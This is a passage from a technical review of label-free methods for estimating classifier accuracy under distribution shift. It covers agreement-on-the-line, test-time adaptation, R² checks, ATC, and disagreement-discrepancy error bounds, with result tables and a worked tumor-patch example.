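| Adapted, various learning rates | 0.993 | 0.977 | 0.759 | 0.76 |
| Adapted, various batch sizes | 0.995 | 0.982 | 0.831 | 0.809 |
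| Adapted, various checkpoints | 0.992 | 0.976 | 0.782 | 0.838 |

Adaptation raised the similarity of the means from 0.69 to 0.99. With BN_Adapt, the standard deviation of this similarity across architectures fell from 0.175 to 0.007. The noise still changes the shape of the covariance in the pixels, but in the adapted features the shift is close to a pure change of scale.

The slope of the accuracy line is a stricter test of the theory, which predicts that it equals the factor by which the means grow or shrink divided by the factor for the standard deviations. Kim and colleagues estimated both factors from the features and compared the predicted slope with the one they fitted to the accuracies. The two differ by less than 0.01 for BN_Adapt. The largest difference is for checkpoints, 0.782 against 0.838. If the intercept is zero, this changes the OOD accuracy of a network with 95% ID accuracy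 by about 1.5 points.

The argument covers only the accuracy line. Kim and colleagues did not analyze agreement theoretically because researchers had not yet worked out when it follows a line for linear classifiers on Gaussian data. In all their experiments, however, the agreement line matched the accuracy line. Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter analyzed agreement theoretically in a similar setting in 2025. Neither paper proves that adaptation must align the features of a deep network.

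### Estimates for adapted networks

The next table compares estimation errors, in percentage points, for the original networks and for networks adapted with ETA. ETA is one of the two methods that Kim and colleagues tested on all three corruption datasets and both WILDS datasets. The corruption results are for the 15 standard types at the highest severity. The second column gives the share of OOD inputs that the networks got wrong.

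| Dataset and networks | Wrong predictions | ATC | Plain agreement | ALine-S | ALine-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, original | 31.38% | 8.31 | 5.45 | 6.02 | 5.87 |
| CIFAR-10-C, ETA | 15.14% | 4.58 | 1.76 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-100-C, original | 59.04% | 5.05 | 6.96 | 7.49 | 7.22 |
| CIFAR-100-C, ETA | 44.27% | 7.15 | 4.96 | 1.44 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet-C, original | 80.41% | 3.95 | 9.06 | 6.00 | 5.95 |
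| ImageNet-C, ETA | 56.56% | 10.21 | 8.02 | 3.66 | 3.72 |
| Camelyon17, original | 34.07% | 14.91 | 11.95 | 12.88 | 13.46 |
| Camelyon17, ETA | 16.43% | 3.05 | 5.33 | 2.24 | 1.42 |
| iWildCam, original | 50.27% | 7.12 | 3.00 | 3.53 | 2.82 |
| iWildCam, ETA | 46.49% | 6.61 | 4.62 | 2.14 | 2.82 |

Adapting the models with ETA reduced ALine-D's error on Camelyon17 from 13.46 points to 1.42, and TENT reduced it to 2.27. Before adaptation, plain agreement had a smaller error there than either version of ALine, so fitting a line did not help. On CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, adaptation reduced ALine-D's error to less than a point.

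The error of 13.46 is also more than twice the 5.47 that Baek and colleagues reported for ALine-D on Camelyon17. The two studies used different networks, and Kim and colleagues included some whose feature layers kept their random starting weights. When there is no linear trend, ALine's error depends heavily on which networks are in the set.

Some of the gain on Camelyon17 does not come from agreement. ETA halved the share of wrong predictions, and the estimation error of ATC, which uses no line, fell from 14.91 to 3.05. ALine-D was still more accurate than ATC, but by less than two points. On CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, by contrast, ETA made ATC's estimates worse and ALine's better.

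### Where adaptation helps less

Among the corruption datasets, adaptation helped ALine-D least on ImageNet-C. The best adaptation method only reduced its error from 5.95 to 3.72, and BN_Adapt raised it slightly, to 6.09. After BN_Adapt, difference of confidences had an error of 2.63, less than half of ALine-D's. Without any adaptation, ATC had an error of 3.95, close to ALine-D's best. However, the original networks classified only about a fifth of these images correctly, so even a perfect estimate would mostly confirm that they are unusable. ETA did not change ALine-D's error on iWildCam.

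The effect is also weaker for networks without batch normalization. On Gaussian noise, unadapted networks with layer normalization have similarities of 0.935 for the means and 0.854 for the covariances, well above the values for batch normalization. The R² of their accuracy line is still only 0.56, so fairly good alignment is not enough to produce a strong line. SAR strengthened the lines of vision transformers, though less consistently than the other methods did for networks with batch normalization. Kim and colleagues conjecture that batch normalization concentrates most of the shift in its stored statistics, where it is easy to remove, while other networks spread it over all their weights.

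The effect of adaptation also depends on which part of the network changes. After adaptation with T3A, which changes only the final classifier, the R² was 0.80 for the accuracy line and 0.46 for the agreement line. T3A leaves the features unchanged, so the misalignment probably remains. Kim and colleagues name adaptation without batch normalization as an open problem, especially when test inputs don't arrive in large batches.

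Recomputing the batch normalization statistics is unlikely to repair a reversed shortcut, because they are averaged over all the test images, whatever their class. In the example with cows and camels, if both animals are equally common, swapping the ground they stand on leaves the mean and variance of each feature unchanged. BN_Adapt would then correct nothing, and the classifier with the best ID accuracy would remain the worst one on the new pictures. The good results on Camelyon17 don't settle the question, because Kim and colleagues did not vary the length of the original training there, and varying it is what produced the falling lines of Teney and colleagues.

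Finally, the estimate applies to the adapted network, not the original. A hospital that has to keep using a fixed version of its tumor classifier learns only how accurate an adapted version would be, and the two accuracies can differ widely. On Camelyon17, the original networks misclassified 34% of the patches and the ETA versions misclassified 16%. The adapted network also keeps changing as it processes new batches, so its measured accuracy is an average over all the versions that made the predictions. If the staining changes again, the hospital has to measure agreement again and fit a new line.

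## What the check on the agreement line can and cannot detect

A developer can easily fit a new line but still has to decide whether to trust it. Baek and colleagues think ALine has an advantage over other label-free methods here, because the developer can compute the R² of the agreement line without OOD labels, and a low R² is a sign that the estimate is unsafe. ATC and the other confidence methods give an estimate on every dataset without any such sign. Later results support treating a low R² as a warning, but they also show that a high R² is only weak evidence that the estimate is reliable.

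### The check and its threshold

After fitting the agreement line, the developer computes

R² = 1 − (sum of squared residuals) / (sum of squared deviations of the OOD agreements from their average)

with all agreements in probits, and uses the estimates only if R² is above a threshold. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* set the threshold at 0.95. Baek and colleagues had used that number only to sort eight shifts into strong and weak, and neither paper derives it from the size of error a developer could accept.

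In the 2024 study, the threshold excluded 12 shifts, all of them tests of linear classifiers on CLIP features. Ten were image corruptions (noise and glass blur), and the other two were iWildCam and Camelyon17. ALine-D's error, as a percentage of the true score, averaged 47% over these shifts and 8% over the 16 datasets, or parts of datasets, that passed, so the check did remove the worst cases. ATC had a smaller error than ALine-D on 11 of the 12 excluded shifts and averaged 23%. That makes it the better choice when a shift fails the check, though its error is still large.

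The R² threshold has to be strict. Eleven of the excluded shifts had an R² between 0.85 and 0.93, which looks like a good fit on a plot. On CIFAR-100-C, ALine-D was off by 66% for glass blur and 35% for Gaussian noise, though both had an R² of 0.93. R² also did not rank the excluded shifts by error. Camelyon17 had the lowest R², 0.59, and the smallest error, 10%. Its error was small partly because the dataset has two equally common classes, so few classifiers score much below 50%, which limits the percentage error.

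### Errors on the shifts that passed

The next table gives percentage errors for 11 of the 16 entries that passed the check. The models were randomly initialized linear classifiers on CLIP features for the image tasks, and several base models with random heads for the language tasks.

| OOD data | ATC | AC | DoC | Plain agreement | ALine-S | ALine-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 2.60 | 4.93 | 5.36 | 16.95 | 1.99 | 1.95 |
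| CIFAR-10-C, corruptions that passed | 6.90 | 11.49 | 11.91 | 17.39 | 4.73 | 5.44 |
| ImageNet-C, corruptions that passed | 15.90 | 22.83 | 13.42 | 32.27 | 14.17 | 15.03 |
| ImageNetV2 | 3.02 | 15.53 | 8.43 | 22.21 | 8.43 | 8.44 |
| fMoW | 12.17 | 19.87 | 8.76 | 141.31 | 7.29 | 14.26 |
| OfficeHome, Art | 38.52 | 19.68 | 44.40 | 40.60 | 13.94 | 17.78 |
| OfficeHome, Product | 84.18 | 63.05 | 75.44 | 39.88 | 11.78 | 14.64 |
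| Amazon questions | 24.35 | 34.93 | 7.31 | 26.46 | 4.93 | 3.61 |
| New Wikipedia questions | 5.18 | 25.96 | 7.50 | 25.24 | 6.58 | 6.33 |
| MNLI Mismatched | 12.00 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| SNLI | 6.30 | 3.80 | 8.40 | 2.50 | 2.10 | 2.90 |

ALine-D's errors run from 0.55% to 17.78% across shifts that all had an agreement R² above 0.95. For a classifier with a true accuracy of 70%, an error of 17.78% is more than 12 percentage points. The smallest error, on MNLI, is the least impressive, because accuracy hardly changes between the dataset's two halves and most of the methods do well there.

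Even when a shift passes the check, another method may be more accurate than ALine. ALine-D had a smaller error than ATC on 13 of the 16 entries, often by a wide margin, but on ImageNetV2 ATC was off by 3.02% and ALine-D by 8.44%. Baek and colleagues had also found ATC more accurate on that shift, with different networks. On fMoW both ATC and DoC beat ALine-D. The comparison is uneven for the question-answering data, because the confidence methods have no natural version for F1 and estimate the share of exact matches instead.

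The check also doesn't show which of the two ALine estimators is more accurate. In the 2022 comparison, ALine-D was at least as accurate as ALine-S on all ten shifts. Here ALine-S was more accurate on 12 of 16, and on fMoW its error was about half as large as ALine-D's. A developer without OOD labels can't tell which result applies to her models.

### A straight line with the wrong slope

R² is high whenever the points lie close to some straight line, whatever its slope and intercept. Multiplying all the OOD agreements, in probits, by the same positive number would change the slope and intercept but not R².

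In the earlier example with three image classifiers, the pairs agreed on 81%, 75% and 73% of the OOD data. The agreement line had an R² of 0.997, and ALine-S estimated 84.3% for model 1. If the pairs had instead agreed on 87.3%, 81.0% and 78.7%, which multiplies each probit by 1.3, the R² would still be 0.997, but ALine-S would estimate 90.4%. If model 1 is right on 84% of the OOD data, this second estimate is six points too high, and the check does not detect the error.

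This silent failure has happened with real models. On CIFAR-10.2 the agreement line had an R² of 0.996, but its slope was 0.839 while the accuracy line's was 0.768. ALine-D's average error there was 3.93 points. On the snow images of CIFAR-10-C the agreement line fit less well (R² of 0.974), yet the error was only 1.32 points. The fine-tuned copies that differed only in the order of their training data are a worse case, because their strong agreement line lay close to the diagonal.

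R² also depends on which models the developer includes. Suppose the pairs scatter around a line of slope 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1 probits, or about 2.3 percentage points for rates near 85%. The next table shows how R² changes when only the spread of the ID agreements varies.

| Standard deviation of the ID agreements, in probits | R² |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.59 |
| 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 0.60 | 0.96 |

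Adding some half-trained networks widens the spread of agreement values, which can turn a failed check into a passed one even though the points scatter around the line as much as before. The wider spread does make the slope more certain, so adding these networks is legitimate, but a set with an R² of 0.96 and another with an R² of 0.85 may have equally noisy agreements.

Comparing sets of models built in different ways can reveal some wrong slopes. The copies with random heads and the copies with shuffled data lay on the same accuracy line but had different agreement lines, so at least one agreement line had to be wrong. A developer could see that difference without labels, but could not tell which line was right. If two sets had the same agreement line, it might still be wrong for both. The 2024 study advises against using agreement as the only signal of OOD performance.

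### Two labelings with the same agreements

No check based on the unlabeled data can work for every shift, even one that uses more of that data than R² does. An example with invented numbers shows why. Three networks classify 100 tissue patches from a new hospital, and the last two columns give two possible sets of correct labels.

| Patches | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Labeling A | Labeling B |
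|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | tumor | tumor | tumor | tumor | tumor |
| 18 | healthy | healthy | healthy | healthy | healthy |
| 18 | healthy | healthy | healthy | healthy | tumor |
| 8 | healthy | healthy | tumor | healthy | healthy |
| 8 | healthy | tumor | healthy | healthy | healthy |
| 8 | tumor | healthy | healthy | healthy | healthy |

Each network is right on 92 patches under labeling A and on 74 under labeling B. Every pair agrees on 84 patches under both labelings, so the agreement line, its R² and the ALine estimates are identical. The images and the networks' confidences are also identical, so ATC and every other label-free method would give the same estimate for both. The labeled ID data can't show which labeling is correct if the 18 patches in the third row look unlike anything from the original hospitals, for instance because a new stain makes some tumors look healthy.

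Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove the general result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, the paper that introduced ATC. In their setup, the developer has unlimited data, so she knows the full distributions of labeled ID data and of OOD inputs. Without further assumptions, she can determine the OOD accuracy of any given classifier only if these distributions leave one possible value for the probability of each label given an OOD input.

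The proof builds a classifier whose accuracy the developer can't determine. Suppose two rules for the label probabilities in a two-class task both fit everything she knows. The classifier predicts class 0 wherever the first rule gives class 1 a higher probability than the second rule does, and class 1 wherever the first rule gives it a lower probability. It makes more errors under the first rule than under the second, and she can't tell from what she knows which rule is true.

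Under some assumptions, the developer can compute OOD accuracy without OOD labels. Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not. If the OOD inputs also stay within the range of the ID inputs, she can reweight labeled ID examples to match the OOD mix. Under *label shift*, the classes become more or less common while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, and a different reweighting works. Both methods require her to know which kind of shift she has.

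Garg and colleagues show this with two overlapping normal distributions. For example, suppose the ID data have two equally common classes, whose inputs are centered on −1 and 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and 80% of the OOD inputs come from the distribution centered on −1. A classifier that predicts the class centered on 1 for every input above 1 has an OOD accuracy of 88.2% under label shift and 77.2% under covariate shift. A classifier that divides the inputs at 0 has an accuracy of 84.1% under either shift, so Garg and colleagues overstate their result when they say that the two accuracies differ for every classifier. This doesn't affect their conclusion, which needs only one classifier for which the accuracies differ.

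The theorem covers arbitrary classifiers, and the accuracy of ordinary trained networks may be easier to estimate than that of the classifier in the proof. ALine relies on this possibility. It assumes that the networks' agreements and accuracies lie on the same line under the given shift, but R² tests only whether the agreements lie on a line.

Methods can fail when the kind of shift changes. In Garg and colleagues' experiments on Living-17, a dataset built from groups of related ImageNet classes, ATC's average error rose from 4.2 points when the shifted images showed the same subclasses as the training images to 11.4 points when they showed new subclasses of the same groups. For plain agreement, the error rose from 9.9 to 23.5 points.

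### An upper bound on the error

If the unlabeled data leaves several labelings open, a developer can look for one that would be bad for her classifier and still plausible. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, do this with a second classifier, called the critic. For a classifier h and a critic h′, the *disagreement discrepancy* is

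Δ(h, h′) = (share of OOD inputs on which they differ) − (share of ID inputs on which they differ)

If the critic always gave the correct label, Δ would be exactly the increase in the classifier's error from ID to OOD data. Nobody has such a critic without OOD labels, so Rosenfeld and Garg train one to make Δ as large as possible:

1. They give a linear critic the classifier's final features, or its logits, as input.
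2. They train the critic to match the classifier's predictions on ID inputs and to differ from them on OOD inputs. For the OOD part they use a new loss, log₂(1 + exp(z − m)), where z is the critic's score for the class the classifier chose and m is its average score for the other classes.
3. They repeat the training with different starting weights and settings and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out data, which makes the bound more cautious.
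4. They add up the ID error, the discrepancy and an allowance for sampling error.

The result is

OOD error ≤ ID error + Δ(h, h′) + √((n_ID + 4 n_OOD) × log(1/δ) / (2 n_ID n_OOD))

where n_ID and n_OOD are the numbers of held-out inputs, log is the natural logarithm and δ is the accepted probability that the sampling allowance is too small. Suppose a classifier has an ID error of 5%, and the best critic differs from it on 2% of the ID inputs and 20% of the OOD inputs. The discrepancy is 18 points. With 2,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 0.01, the allowance is 7.6 points, so the OOD error is at most 30.6% and the accuracy at least 69.4%. With 10,000 of each, the allowance shrinks to 3.4 points.

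The bound holds if the correct labels produce no larger a discrepancy than the trained critic does. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, so a developer can't verify it separately beforehand. They argue that it is reasonable because the critic is trained to make a particular classifier fail, while the correct labels aren't chosen for that purpose. Earlier research also suggests that simple functions of a network's features can remain accurate under large shifts. In the tumor example, the bound would cover labeling B if a linear critic could disagree with the classifier on at least 18 more patches in 100 at the new hospital than on ID data.

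Rosenfeld and Garg identified in advance that the assumption is doubtful for domain-adversarial training, which pushes a network toward features that look the same on ID and OOD data. This keeps any critic's discrepancy small, even if the classifier is wrong on many OOD inputs.

The evaluation of the bound covers 11 image benchmarks and compares it with confidence methods, but not with ALine. The next table leaves out the domain-adversarial networks. A prediction is safe if the true error is no higher than the predicted error.

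| Method | Average error, in points | Safe predictions | Average overestimate of accuracy when unsafe, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 6.7 | 30% | 8.4 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 6.9 | 26% | 8.5 |
| AC | 10.6 | 12% | 11.8 |
| Bound, using features | 28.1 | 100% | 0 |
| Bound, using logits | 15.0 | 99% | 0.1 |
| Bound, using logits, without the sampling allowance | 8.3 | 76% | 7.2 |

The bound is safer than the other methods' predictions, but looser. Its logit version misses the true accuracy by 15 points on average, more than twice ATC's error, and is nearly always too low. Using features instead of logits gives the critic more freedom to disagree, which loosens the bound further. For a few shifts with as few as 68 test images, the allowance for sampling error alone exceeds 18 points. With domain-adversarial networks, 75% of the logit bounds were safe, compared with at most 18%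 of the other methods' predictions.

A developer could try to get the same safety by subtracting a margin from ATC's estimate. Rosenfeld and Garg tested this by choosing the margin on all datasets but one and applying it to the remaining one. The adjusted methods produced a somewhat smaller share of safe predictions than intended, and their average errors were larger than the bound's.

The critic's training also provides a rough check on the bound. When Rosenfeld and Garg gave the critic too few features, it learned to match the classifier's ID predictions much more slowly. They turned this slowdown into a score that correlates with how tight the bound is, so a developer can accept a tighter bound at a higher risk that it fails.

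*ODD* (2025) tries to improve the method by accounting for the overlap between ID and OOD inputs. ID labels are informative in that region, so a critic that disagrees freely there may make the bound looser than necessary. The paper also gives a more general bound, with an extra term for cases where the correct labeling rule differs between ID and OOD data. The term is zero when the rule stays the same, and measuring it would require OOD labels.

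*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) examines the losses used to train critics. Counts of disagreements don't change smoothly with the critic's weights, so researchers train it on a smooth substitute for the discrepancy. If the substitute isn't consistent, the critic may fall short of the largest discrepancy even with unlimited data. The bound is then too low, and the developer has no way to notice.

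### What a few labels add

Measuring accuracy on a random sample of labeled OOD inputs requires none of these assumptions. If the true accuracy is 80%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 4 points with 100 labels and 2 points with 400. The measured accuracy falls within two standard errors of the true accuracy about 95% of the time, so 100 labels are enough to distinguish a classifier with 80% accuracy from one with 65%, but not from one with 76%.

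Such a sample can test an ALine estimate. The next table gives the chance of detecting from the labels that an estimate is too high, at a 5% significance level and assuming a true accuracy of 80%.

| Labels | Estimate 4 points too high | 8 points too high | 12 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17% | 52% | 85% |
| 400 | 52% | 98% | over 99% |

A hundred labels would thus probably catch an error as large as the one on OfficeHome and probably miss one like that on CIFAR-10.2. The accuracy measured on those labels can also be averaged with ALine's estimate, but this may help little. If ALine's typical error on similar shifts is 2 points and the sample's standard error is 4, the best weighted average puts 80% of the weight on ALine and has a typical error of 1.8 points. The labels are therefore mainly useful for detecting when the line is wrong.

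Choosing which inputs to label can save work when the goal is to pick the better of two classifiers rather than to estimate their accuracy. Two classifiers can differ in accuracy only through the inputs on which they disagree, so labels on other inputs don't help with that choice. The CODA method of Kay and colleagues uses such disagreements and needs far fewer labels than earlier methods, which often took several hundred or several thousand. Labels selected this way are not a random sample, so a classifier's score on them is not an estimate of its accuracy. Other methods correct for the selection by weighting the labels, but Kay and colleagues note that these estimates vary a lot until many labels have been collected.

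In the tumor example, labeling only the patches on which the networks disagree could not distinguish labeling A from labeling B, because all three networks call the 18 doubtful patches healthy. A pathologist would have to check patches on which the networks agree. If she checked five random patches from the 36 that every network calls healthy, she would have a 98% chance of finding at least one tumor under labeling B, and would find none under labeling A.
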